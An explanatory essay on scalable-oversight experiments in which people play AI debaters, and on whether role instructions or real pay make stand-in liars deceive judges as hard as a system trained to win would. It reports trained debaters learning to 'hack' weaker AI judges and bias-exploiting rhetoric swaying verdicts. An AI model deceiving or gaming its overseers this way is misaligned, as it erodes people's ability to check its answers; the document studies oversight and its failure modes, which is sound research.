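# Instructed Roles and Real Payoffs in Human Experiments on AI Oversight

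## People standing in for AI systems in oversight experiments

Oversight experiments test ways for people to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. In some of these experiments, no AI takes part, and two people stand in for a future AI system. Both know the facts of a question, and they argue before a third person who does not. One defends the true answer and the other a false one, and the third person has to work out which answer is true. Researchers treat the outcome as evidence of how well people could supervise such a system, but it can serve as evidence only if the person defending the false answer tries hard to deceive and is good at it.

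In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories in front of a judge. One debate was about *The Cool War*, a spy story that both debaters had read but the judge had not. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells small arms to two Cubans. One debater argued for the true answer, that he wants them as scapegoats for his own plan. The other had to argue that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Before the debate, the judge gave the true answer a 50% chance of being correct. That estimate fell to 30% after the opening statements, in which the debater with the false answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". It rose to 60% after a second exchange, and to 99% after the honest debater presented a passage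 in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car.

In another session on the same question, the judge faced a single adviser, who defended the false answer through eleven speeches. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the adviser quoted the Cubans' arrest but left out the next lines, in which they complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge suspected that something was missing but still gave the false answer a 60% probability at the end. The two transcripts suggest that skill at deception in this setting is largely knowing what not to quote, but Michael and colleagues picked them because they were striking, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

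### Why people took the AI's place

Much of the training of current AI systems relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from answers that only look good. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have little reason to do the hard work of being right. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. The problem gets harder as the system becomes more capable. In an earlier study of four oversight games, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward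 Stronger Models* (2026), success rates fell under every protocol as the overseen system grew stronger.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, and rewarding whichever one the judge believed. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and the judge can reach answers they could not have found alone. The proposal depends heavily on this assumption, which is largely a claim about human judges.

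Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should test debate without waiting for better AI. No system at the time could argue a real question in ordinary language, and earlier work had kept to toy tasks. They proposed having people play both debaters, which requires no machine learning. Interface designers use a similar technique, the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, but in Irving and Askell's version participants know that the debaters are people. They also expected findings about judges to carry over, at least in part, to later training methods, because people would stay the same as algorithms changed.

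Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* debate strategy is honest. Debaters picked at random might lose when they lie simply because they haven't practised lying, and researchers would then wrongly credit the protocol. Irving and Askell therefore wanted to find or train debaters who play the game well before measuring the judge. They also required the task to have a known true answer, a plausible false answer, some facts that the judge can check, and no "tells", meaning human signs of lying, such as tone of voice or a long pause, that an AI would not give.

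"AI Safety via Debate" describes a prototype game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and debate which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and, at the end, one pixel from each of them. In informal play the honest debater usually won. But a judge can ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can read the details off the picture, while the liar has to invent them quickly, which a machine might do without difficulty.

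### Debate, consultancy and decomposition

A protocol sets who argues, who sees what and who decides. In *debate*, two informed debaters defend opposing answers before a less informed judge, as in the Pashkov session that ended at 99%. The session with the lone adviser was a *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate. One informed adviser defends a single answer, which is false half the time, and the judge may ask questions but hears from nobody else. Because of this even split, the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer, as in debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In RLHF, a single system also faces a single evaluator, but nobody instructs the system to mislead.

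*Judge accuracy* is the share of sessions in which the judge ends on the correct answer. Guessing between two answers gives 50%. The measure ignores confidence, so a judge who ends 60% confident in the false answer counts as wrong, just like one who is certain of it. It also mixes what the judge learned from the session with what the judge believed beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked their judges for an answer both before and after the session. In their experiments, which had 507 human judges, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not raise it (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

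*Decomposition* splits a hard question into small parts that different people answer without seeing the whole. The research group Ought tested this idea on people. Its *Factored Cognition* project starts from a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand parts of it to a hundred fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and, in the extended version, can call on a hundred copies of its own.

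Ought (2020) ran an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then backed the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations on the other side. Other participants each saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed. No judge saw the whole argument, as a judge in a debate usually does, and an expert with a false claim had to get every step past people who could not see what it was being used to support.

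### What a stand-in has to reproduce

When developers train an AI to debate, its effort depends on that training rather than on choice. The training rewards wins over many debates, so winning arguments become more frequent, including misleading ones if judges fall for them. The argument for debate assumes this pressure. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) says both debaters have to be "optimized to win". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes one example of such training (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI supplies the feedback). A debater called Alice wins if her answer to a problem is correct, and her opponent Bob wins if it is not. Carro and colleagues note other recent work in which trained debaters learned to "hack" a weaker AI judge, that is, to win by exploiting its mistakes. A person playing a debater is informative about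 such systems only to the extent that he or she argues as something under that pressure would.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a debater might gain from rhetoric alone. They showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories, after rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a bias through early framing, a fallacy, jargon or length. The rewrites left the facts of the story unchanged, and half accused the real culprit and half an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge in advance, so this is the effect of hand-picked rhetoric, which is roughly what training for wins would produce. A human debater who doesn't think of such devices, or chooses not to use them,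 lacks that advantage.

A participant asked to deceive a judge may fail for lack of *willingness*, *effort* or *skill*. Some people dislike lying even when an experimenter has asked them to, and they may soften the false case or concede early. Defending a false answer about a story of several thousand words takes effort, because the debater has to search the story for passages that can be read in a second way, and can easily stop after finding one. A willing, hard-working participant may still lack the skill and make a case that collapses at the judge's first question. Irving and Askell wrote that human debaters may do badly "either out of inclination or ability". They added that experts outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy may have practice only in telling the truth.

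In all of these cases, a researcher reading the transcript sees a judge who was not fooled, but the remedies differ. Better pay might change how willing people are and how hard they work, while skill probably requires practice or selecting people who already have it.

Using AI debaters instead of human ones does not remove the difficulty. Because developers tune their models to be truthful, Carro and colleagues worried that two AI debaters would drift towards a shared position and restate the same content in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning. They also prompted the model rather than training it to win, so their debaters, like many human ones, were acting on an instruction.

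When the dishonest debater plays weakly, judges reject false answers easily, and the protocol looks safer than it would be against a capable deceiver. Weak play by the honest debater makes the protocol look worse than it is, because judges reject true answers that a better advocate could have saved. Irving and Askell describe informal trials at OpenAI that gave an example of each possibility. In one, two experts who held the same view debated how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem. One of them tried to lie, and every judge picked the truthful one. This may mean that debate worked, or only that the liar was not good enough. In an earlier debate, on computational complexity, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed.

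The honest side's mistakes are much easier to find than the dishonest side's. Michael and colleagues could compare a lost debate with the story and see which passage the honest debater should have quoted. They found that the honest debater had failed to quote such a passage in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. To find the dishonest side's mistakes, they would have had to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. They acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may miss strong strategies or "give up too easily". Undetected mistakes on the dishonest side are more worrying, because Irving and Askell most feared an experiment that approves a scheme that does not work.

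Consultancy has no opponent to compensate when a judge trusts the consultant too readily, and the consultant's strength matters even more directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate with them. A weak human consultant would therefore make consultancy look safer than it is.

### Instruction, rank and pay

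Researchers have tried to get participants to perform their roles well in several ways. The simplest is a *role instruction*, which tells a participant which goal to pursue without tying pay to success. The quantum-computing debate seems to have used only a role instruction, since one expert was assigned to lie and Irving and Askell mention no reward for doing it well. Michael and colleagues also ranked participants on leaderboards by average score and asked them to raise it, though the judges' hourly wage did not depend on the score. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers a bonus of $0.10 each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer and $0.50 for an incorrect one, because a convincing case for a false answer is harder to write.

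Participants have much the same task under all of these arrangements, which is to convince the judge of a given answer. The arrangements differ in what participants lose by doing it half-heartedly. Someone who has only an instruction, and who tires of defending a falsehood, loses nothing by easing off. A ranked debater loses some standing, and Parrish and colleagues' writers lost fifty cents for every judge they failed to deceive.

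These differences may not matter. Twelve of the nineteen participants in Michael and colleagues' study came from a university debate team, and debaters may want to win any argument they are assigned. Fifty cents may be too little to motivate anyone; induced-value theory, from economics, describes the conditions a payment must meet to give a participant a goal. Payment could also make participants work longer without making them lie better.

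Researchers still need to establish whether people told to defend a false answer try as hard and deceive as skillfully as they would under *real stakes*, where their actions change what they receive. If they do, the results of instruction-only experiments on debate and decomposition need little reinterpretation. If they don't, judges in those experiments were accurate partly because the liars weren't really trying, and would be less accurate against a system trained to win.

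## What a payment must do to give a participant a goal

To test whether a market reaches the right price, an economist has to know how much the traders value the goods. In a laboratory, the experimenter cannot observe volunteers' own tastes. Vernon Smith developed a solution in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967 and published it in *Experimental economics* (1976). Participants trade tokens that have no use of their own, and the experimenter promises to redeem them for cash at set rates. By setting the rates, the experimenter determines how much participants want the tokens. Economists call a preference created this way an *induced value*.

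Debate researchers have much the same problem. No participant arrives at a session wanting to convince a judge that Pashkov sold guns to make trouble for the Americans, so the researcher has to give them that goal.

### How a reward replaces a participant's own tastes

Suppose an experimenter will pay a buyer $5 for her first token, $4 for her second and $3 for her third, and tokens cost $3.50 each. She gains $1.50 on the first and 50 cents on the second but would lose 50 cents on the third, so she buys two. Her wealth and tastes don't affect this choice, as long as she prefers more money to less. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gave a general version of this example and compared the tokens to company shares. Without the right to cash, a buyer has as little reason to collect tokens as an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock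 with no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

Let M(x) be the payment for outcome x, and let U(M) be a participant's satisfaction from M dollars. The experimenter doesn't know U and assumes only that it always rises with M. Then U(M(x)) is greater than U(M(y)) exactly when M(x) is greater than M(y). The participant therefore ranks the outcomes by the payments the experimenter chose for them.

In the 2026 lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy points out that this argument assumes that choosing takes no effort and that people care only about their own money. Both assumptions are doubtful in a debate, because finding passages that support a false answer takes work, and a debater who succeeds has misled another person and may mind having done so.

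Debates also have uncertain outcomes. This matters little when there is a single bonus B, which the debater wins with probability p, because expected satisfaction is then p·U(B) + (1 − p)·U(0), which rises with p for anyone who prefers more money to less. With bonuses from several judges, the debater's attitude to risk matters. A cautious debater may prefer an argument that reliably fools half the judges to one that fools either all or none, even if the riskier argument would fool more on average.

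### The conditions on the reward

Smith stated the conditions for inducing a value most fully in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Cox and Sadiraj (2018) note in *Incentives* that he credited saliency, dominance and privacy to the economist Louis Wilde.

*Nonsatiation* means that a participant with a free choice between two options that differ only in the size of the reward always takes the larger one. Without it, U might stop rising and the ranking argument would fail. Money usually meets this condition, but other rewards may not. For example, a student who needs one course credit has no use for a second.

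*Saliency* means that the reward depends on the participant's actions in a way the participant understands. A fee for turning up is not salient, because participants keep it whatever they do. Participants also have to believe that the experimenter will pay. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy recalls the psychologist Sidney Siegel's warning that students had become so used to hoaxes in experiments that they might not believe a promise of payment.

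*Dominance* means that the reward outweighs the participant's other motives, which the experimenter cannot observe. These may include a desire to please the experimenter, enjoyment of the task and boredom (Rosch, Fooks and colleagues, 2019). In a market experiment, traders may ignore a deal that would earn them almost nothing, because bidding is a nuisance. Smith therefore paid buyers and sellers a five-cent commission on top of their trading profits.

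*Privacy* means that participants know only their own payoffs, so they can't act on envy, generosity or rivalry over what others earn. Smith tested a market in which all buyers placed the same value on a token and all sellers had the same cost, which was below that value, but one side had more units to trade. In theory, competition gives all the gains to the side with fewer units. Cox and Sadiraj report that making everyone's values and costs public held the market back from this outcome, apparently because participants cared about what the others earned.

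Healy also lists *parallelism*, the claim that laboratory results hold outside the laboratory. This is separate from motivation, because a researcher can give a human debater a strong wish to win and still not know whether an AI trained to win would argue the same way.

The table shows how the conditions apply to arrangements that oversight researchers have used or could use, assuming they want to give participants the goal of winning the judge over.

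| Arrangement | Nonsatiation | Saliency | Dominance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | Met | Not met | Not met, since winning earns nothing | Met if wages are private |
| Leaderboard | Met only for people who care about rank | Met if they know the scoring rule | Unknown, and different for each person | Not met |
| Bonus for each judge persuaded | Met | Met if they know and believe the rule | Depends on the amount | Met if earnings are private |

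An hourly wage brings people to the session and may keep them there. But debaters earn the same hourly rate whether or not they persuade anyone, so the wage gives them no reason to persuade beyond the role instruction itself. If they defend false answers well, they do so for some reason other than the wage.

A leaderboard works only if participants wish to come first, and privacy, as Healy notes, is meant to remove that wish. In experiments that Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel described in a 1963 book, two participants acted as competing firms. They competed harder when a bonus went to whichever of them earned more, and cooperated when the bonus was for high joint earnings. Such competitiveness may not be a serious problem in a debate, because a debater who badly wants to beat the opponent has the goal the researcher intended. A greater weakness is that a leaderboard doesn't motivate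 people who don't care about rank, and the researcher cannot easily tell who they are. If it ranks people by average score, each debate also affects rank less as the number of debates grows.

A bonus for each persuaded judge comes closest to meeting the conditions, although it may be too small to satisfy dominance. Keeping earnings private cannot entirely remove other people's interests from a debate, because a debater who knows that judges are paid for correct answers also knows that deceiving a judge costs that judge money.

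### A model of effort for a dishonest debater

*Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (Smith and Walker, 1993) drops the assumption that making a choice takes no effort. In its model, participants weigh the benefit of getting closer to the best decision against the effort required, and they stop short of the best decision when further improvement is worth less to them than that effort.

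The same idea works for a debater who chooses how much effort, e, to put into a case. Let p(e) be the probability that the judge picks the debater's answer, B the bonus for success, m(e) the value of any other motives and c(e) the cost of the effort, all in dollars except the probability. The debater chooses e to make this as large as possible:

B·p(e) + m(e) − c(e)

For a debater with a false answer, the other motives include at least two that pull in opposite directions. One is the satisfaction of playing the role well, s(e). The other is the *lying cost*, l(e), meaning the money or advantage that a person would give up to avoid telling a lie. The debater now maximises:

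B·p(e) + s(e) − l(e) − c(e)

A debater's aversion to lying affects how hard they work only to the extent that it grows with effort. Someone who feels equally bad about any false case, however well argued, may refuse the role but has no reason to play it badly after accepting it, but someone who feels worse as the case becomes more misleading will hold back. The aversion may also depend on the method. Gneezy distinguishes a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false, from deception, which can use true statements. The adviser who quoted the passage about the Cubans' arrest and left out the next lines deceived the judge with a genuine quotation, which some people may find easier than inventing something.

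A debater keeps working until a little more effort is no longer worth it. Here s′(e) is the extra satisfaction from a little more effort, and the other primed terms are defined the same way. If the net burden of each extra hour rises as the debater works longer, a debater with only an instruction stops where s′(e) = l′(e) + c′(e), and a debater with a bonus stops where B·p′(e) + s′(e) = l′(e) + c′(e). The bonus adds B·p′(e), its size multiplied by the improvement in the chance of winning.

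The instruction alone produces as much effort as the bonus only in special cases. Extra effort may not improve the chance of winning (p′(e) = 0). The debater may already be working as long as the session allows, or may dislike lying so much that they make no effort even with the bonus. The bonus may also reduce the satisfaction of playing the role by as much as it adds in money.

An example with invented numbers shows how these cases differ. A debater can prepare for up to three hours. With no preparation, she has a 20% chance of fooling the judge, and each hour adds 10 percentage points. Preparing for e hours has a total effort cost of e² dollars. Each hour also gives her $4 of satisfaction from playing the role well and a lying cost of $2. Under an instruction alone, she maximises 4e − 2e − e², so she prepares for one hour and has a 30% chance of success. A $20 bonus for fooling the judge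 adds an expected 20 × 0.10, or $2, per hour, so she prepares for two hours and has a 40% chance.

| Debater (all numbers invented) | Satisfaction per hour | Lying cost per hour | Hours with instruction only | Hours with $20 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debater, false answer | $4 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary debater, true answer | $4 | $0 | 2 | 3 |
| Keen competitor, false answer | $8 | $2 | 3 | 3 |
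| Reluctant liar, false answer | $4 | $7 | 0 | 0 |
| Debater whose extra hours don't help, false answer | $4 | $2 | 1 | 1 |

The keen competitor may resemble the university debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, for whom an instruction could well be enough. The reluctant liar also makes the same effort with and without the bonus, but that effort is none, because this person would need more than $30 to prepare at all. An experiment that finds no difference between paid and unpaid liars therefore hasn't shown that instructions are enough. Showing that would also require knowing how hard the liars worked and whether working harder would have helped them.

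Paying both sides the same bonus also doesn't remove the honest side's advantage. In the example, the ordinary debater works an hour longer for a true answer than for a false one, with or without the bonus. A $20 bonus for the false answer alone would make the two equal at two hours each. Parrish and colleagues' higher rate for false answers works toward closing this gap. The size of the bonus matters too, since with these invented costs, a 50-cent bonus from a single judge would add about a minute and a half of preparation.

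Real researchers cannot fill in such a table, because they don't observe the satisfaction or the lying cost. Smith (1980) called this a principle of indeterminacy, meaning that the experimenter sets the gross value of an outcome but doesn't know its net value to the participant. An experimenter who only assigns a role doesn't set the gross value either. Smith still thought that telling people to act as if profits were real could be "useful and informative", and that people who enjoy the game may pursue make-believe profits much as they would real ones. He expected the results to depend more on the experimenter, the group of participants and the difficulty of the task than they would with real payments. His point about enjoyment is safer for a trader than for a dishonest debater, whose enjoyment of winning competes with a dislike of lying.

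### Objections to induced value

Smith himself came to doubt that experimenters could settle whether a payment was large enough. In *Method in Experiment* (2002), he observed that every experiment tests a theory together with background assumptions, including that the payoffs are adequate. Suppose a theory fails a test, its defender blames low pay, and the experimenter repeats the test with higher pay. If the theory fails again, the defender can ask for still higher pay, and no result could ever count against the theory. If the theory succeeds, the experimenter has found a level of pay at which it works, but the theory did not predict that level.

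In debate research, the same difficulty arises when the protocol does well. If judges see through liars who stand to earn $20, a sceptic can ask what would happen at $200, then at $2,000. No theory of debate specifies how large a bonus would be enough. Smith advised making the test harder each time a hypothesis passes, until it fails, because the failure shows where its limits are. For debate, this would mean raising the liars' bonus in steps and reporting judge accuracy at each step. That seems more useful than arguing about whether one bonus was adequate, though it doesn't account for any skill the liars lack.

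Smith also wrote that instructions can be a powerful treatment in their own right when two people interact. In 1976 he had advised against even giving the tokens a name such as "wheat", in case participants brought in their own ideas about wheat. Gneezy goes further and argues that a meaningful setting can help people understand what they are doing. His main example is the Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to check whether a rule holds. Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave some participants an abstract version with cards and colours, and others a version about the drinking age in a bar. About 20% solved the abstract version and about 60% solved the bar version. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' salary had no significant effect.

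The result supports the use of role instructions. A participant who is told only that they will earn a bonus if the judge chooses answer B has to work out what a good performance looks like. Telling them to defend the answer against an opponent, as a lawyer would, explains much of this. But context can also change what people are willing to do. Gneezy cites an experiment by Abigail Barr and Danila Serra in which participants offered fewer bribes when the instructions used the word "bribe", although another bribery experiment found no significant difference between neutral and realistic wording. Participants told to "lie to the judge" may therefore put in a different amount of effort for the same money than those told to "argue for answer B".

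Gneezy's other objection is that money is one motive among several and can interfere with the rest. According to Gneezy, later research shows that enjoyment of a task can be strong and that payment can weaken it, whereas Smith had thought that enjoyment was usually weak and wore off. A person who likes puzzles may like them less once they are paid work, and people may take a very small payment as a sign that the task is unimportant. Economists call this *crowding out*. In the invented example, a $1 bonus is worth only ten cents for each hour of preparation. If the bonus also reduced the ordinary debater's satisfaction from $4 to $3 an hour, she would prepare for 33 minutes instead of an hour.

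Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, add that participants may want to look clever by deciding quickly, amuse one another, appear generous or do what they think the experimenter wants. Behaviour driven by this last wish is called a *demand effect*. In a debate, it could lead participants to favour either lying or the truth, since one may suppose that the researcher wants a convincing lie and another that the researcher hopes the truth will win.

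These objections weaken the case for paying everyone routinely, but they don't make a role instruction a safe substitute for pay. Enjoyment may be strong enough to replace money, but it can also be absent, so a researcher who relies on it should check that the dishonest debaters are enjoying themselves. A badly chosen bonus may be worse than none, but with a large bonus that debaters understand and believe in, the researcher at least knows one reason they have to try.

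### Whether pay can supply skill

In the model, pay changes effort, e, while skill determines how much a given effort achieves, p(e). Camerer and Hogarth similarly distinguish effort from cognitive capital, their term for a participant's stock of methods for solving a problem. More effort improves performance only if the participant has methods that suit the task. Economists who expect pay to improve performance often assume that participants have them, which is reasonable for clerical work but much less so for deceiving an attentive judge.

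They think useful cognitive capital builds up over days of thought or years of education, and rarely within an experiment of one to three hours. They also warn that stronger incentives may make people who lack the right skills do worse. Cox and Sadiraj make the related point that a larger payment may get a distracted participant to study the task properly, but may do nothing for someone who has misunderstood the task and doesn't know it. A dishonest debater who believes that judges trust long, confident speeches may respond to a bonus by writing longer ones, and never learn that a single well-chosen quotation would have been more persuasive. Practice with feedback from judges would help this debater more than a bigger bonus.

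So paying participants to pursue a goal doesn't give them the skill to achieve it, at least within one session. Over a longer period it might, because Camerer and Hogarth expect incentives to matter a good deal for whether people acquire skills. A debater who will argue for money every week has a reason to study which lies worked. Training an AI system to win debates encourages both effort and skill, since the same reward favours longer searches for evidence and better ways of using it.

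Camerer and Hogarth suggest that experimenters who vary pay because they expect it to matter should perhaps also spend more time measuring and varying education and experience. An oversight experiment could do this by raising the bonus equally for practised and unpractised liars. If only the practised liars then fooled more judges, the unpractised ones lacked skill, and paying them more would not have made the test much harder.

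## Effort: what instructions achieve and what pay adds

In the invented example, a $20 bonus doubled the time an ordinary debater spent on a false case. Only experiments can show how much pay adds to an instruction in practice.

Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, compared three versions of a decoding task that takes concentration but little skill. One version offered no reward for good work, another described a hypothetical reward, and the third paid the reward for real. The hypothetical reward raised effort modestly, and the real one raised it far more. Even drastically larger hypothetical rewards raised effort much less than real ones.

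### Imagined pay

Researchers call two different conditions "unpaid." To measure patience, economists ask people to choose between, say, $100 today and $120 in a year. Even when no one is paid, the question has to name the amounts, so participants imagine receiving them. In an unpaid memory test or clerical task, researchers usually don't mention money at all beyond the fee for taking part. People might treat imagined money much as they treat real money, which would explain why pay often makes no difference to measured patience. *Real Incentives Really Matter* presents the decoding task as a way to test this, because an effort task makes sense with or without any mention of a reward. The results suggest that people can treat imagined money like real money only to a small extent, at least when they have to work for it.

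Hypothetical pay is the closest thing in this research to a role instruction. Someone told to defend the false answer about Pashkov and someone told to imagine earning a dollar for each decoded item both have a new goal and know what would count as success, but neither loses anything by failing. Smith thought make-believe profits could be useful, but in a 1976 passage that Camerer and Hogarth quote, he expected the motives they create to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", meaning the bother of taking part.

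The analogy between an assigned role and hypothetical pay is loose, and a role could motivate people more or less than hypothetical pay does. It may motivate them more because a debater has an opponent to beat and a judge to win over, which many people would enjoy more than decoding. But a debater assigned a false answer may be reluctant to argue it well, since that misleads another person, and decoding raises no such concern. Effort almost always improves results in a decoding task, while a debater can search a story for an hour and find nothing useful. A role instruction also need not mention money, so a debater on an hourly wage somewhat resembles the decoders who read nothing about rewards. A role might therefore produce much more effort than hypothetical pay if it is absorbing, but no more if it is dull.

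The earlier model can include imagined pay by counting an imagined dollar as a fraction θ of a real one. The ordinary debater with a false answer then prepares for 1 + θ hours when she imagines a $20 bonus. If θ is 1, she prepares for two hours, as she would for real money. If θ is 0.1, she adds only six minutes to the hour she would have worked anyway. At that value, an imagined $200 bonus has the same effect as a real $20 one. Since drastically inflating the imagined pay did not close the gap in the decoding task, θ is probably either tiny or smaller for larger sums. In either case, researchers can't replace real pay by describing a bigger prize.

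Drobner and colleagues also varied the fixed fee and fitted a model in which participants weigh the rewards of working harder against the burden. A higher fee made people work harder, even though they kept it whatever they did. According to the model, the fee strengthened non-monetary motives and made people respond more to hypothetical rewards. So a flat wage may matter more than induced-value theory suggests. Debaters on a generous wage may take their role more seriously, perhaps because they feel they owe the researcher good work. But real payments for performance were a far more cost-effective way to increase effort than a higher fee.

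### Choices with nothing at stake

Economists used to insist on paying participants for performance. Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment that didn't. They also reviewed 74 studies that varied pay, and most often found no change in average performance. They concluded that the effect depends on the task, and that editors should stop automatically rejecting unpaid experiments. Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann were more favourable to pay in a 2001 article. They argued that payment mostly improved performance when it made a difference, and doubted that the savings from hypothetical questions were worth the less reliable results.

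Recent evidence on patience and risk favours unpaid choices, which are cheaper to run. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) compared paid and hypothetical choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In the laboratory, in the field and online, hypothetical choices gave basically the same information as paid ones. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant differences between paid and unpaid choices.

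Unpaid choices are less trustworthy when one answer makes the chooser look good or pleases the person asking. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth review, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when they had to pay. People who divide a sum between themselves and a stranger usually keep substantially more when the money is real. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online version with 1,195 participants, in which hypothetical choices clustered around an equal split and choices with £1 at stake varied more.

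In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction similar to those researchers give people playing a role. They recruited 3,000 American adults and told 1,000 of them that any bonuses were hypothetical, but that they should choose "as if they are real". The other 2,000 had a one in ten chance of receiving a bonus. In one task, participants thought of a number from one to ten, saw a random number on the screen and reported whether the two matched. Reporting a match was worth $20, and reporting no match was worth $10. If everyone had been honest, about 10% would have reported a match, but 18.6% did so with hypothetical bonuses and 31.4% with real ones.

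People asked to act as if the money were real were therefore considerably more honest than people who were paid real money. Janas and colleagues suggest that participants like to appear honest, to themselves or to the researcher, and give this up only when they gain something by it. They offer a similar explanation for why 57.2% of people chose to compete against a stranger for hypothetical pay but only 48.1% did so for real pay. Nobody had asked participants to lie, and lying required no skill, so the honesty result is weak evidence of how well people deceive on instruction. It is more relevant to how far they are willing to go. For example, a debater with nothing to gain may choose not to leave out a line that undermines a quotation, because including it feels more decent.

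Paid and unpaid choices can also look similar on average but respond differently to a change in the reward. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), raising the bonus for sharing data from 5 to 50 cents increased the proportion of people who shared from 72.0% to 83.0%. Among people answering about hypothetical bonuses of the same size, the proportion rose only from 78.1% to 79.2%. These figures are for participants who could not see what they were sharing, but the difference between the two increases was about as large for those who could. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows more generally that equal averages don't guarantee equal treatment effects.

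### More effort and better answers

Studies of patience and risk measure preferences, so participants have no correct answers to work towards. Oversight researchers need to know more about tasks that people can do well or badly.

Janas and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each screen. Those with real stakes spent about 50% longer on each word of the instructions for the competition task, and about a third longer on the instructions for Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern. They also spent 13% longer solving nine of these puzzles and got 4.9 right on average, compared with 4.4 for the unpaid group. For this test, the unpaid group's instructions didn't mention bonuses, real or hypothetical, as is usual in psychology. The comparison is therefore between offering pay and not mentioning it, and offering pay led to more work and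 better results.

Without pay, people with above-median incomes scored 0.387 standard deviations higher than those with lower incomes. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) With pay, the gap shrank to 0.109, mainly because people with lower incomes improved more. An unpaid test of ability may therefore partly measure willingness to try without pay. The same problem could affect an oversight experiment that compares, say, students with online workers. If the students deceive judges more often under a role instruction alone, they may be better at deception or just more willing to try without pay.

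Higher pay does not always improve answers, even when it increases effort. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions about one kind of error without a bonus, and then two about another with one. The bonus for a correct answer was either 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000, which was more than the median student's monthly income. Besides the Wason task, the problems included estimates that an irrelevant number could bias, questions about medical tests for rare diseases, and short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

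Students with the very high bonus took about 40% longer to answer. Their accuracy improved significantly only on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, by about 0.20 standard deviations. On the other five types of problem, it was statistically indistinguishable from that of students with the ordinary bonus. With a month's income at stake, students still got between 40% and 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the problem. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, mostly professional researchers, to predict the results. On average, they expected an ordinary bonus to improve performance by 25% over no bonus, and a very high bonus to improve it by another 25%.

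The ordinary bonus did not increase the time students spent. This suggests that unpaid participants already try as hard as modestly paid ones, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two bonuses, because Enke and colleagues assigned the size of the bonus at random but always put the unpaid questions first. Students may have worked carefully at the start because the session was new, and a later loss of interest could have hidden an effect of the bonus.

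Camerer and Hogarth's distinction between effort and cognitive capital explains why the same pay can improve answers in one task and only slow them down in another. They compare a participant to a small firm that needs both labour (effort) and capital (knowledge and skill), in amounts that depend on the task. Pay increases only effort, so it does little to improve results when nearly everyone already does well or when few people know the right method. The students in Nairobi worked longer when the bonus was large, but most of them apparently did not know how to combine the rarity of a disease with the error rate of a test, and did not work it out with another minute of thought.

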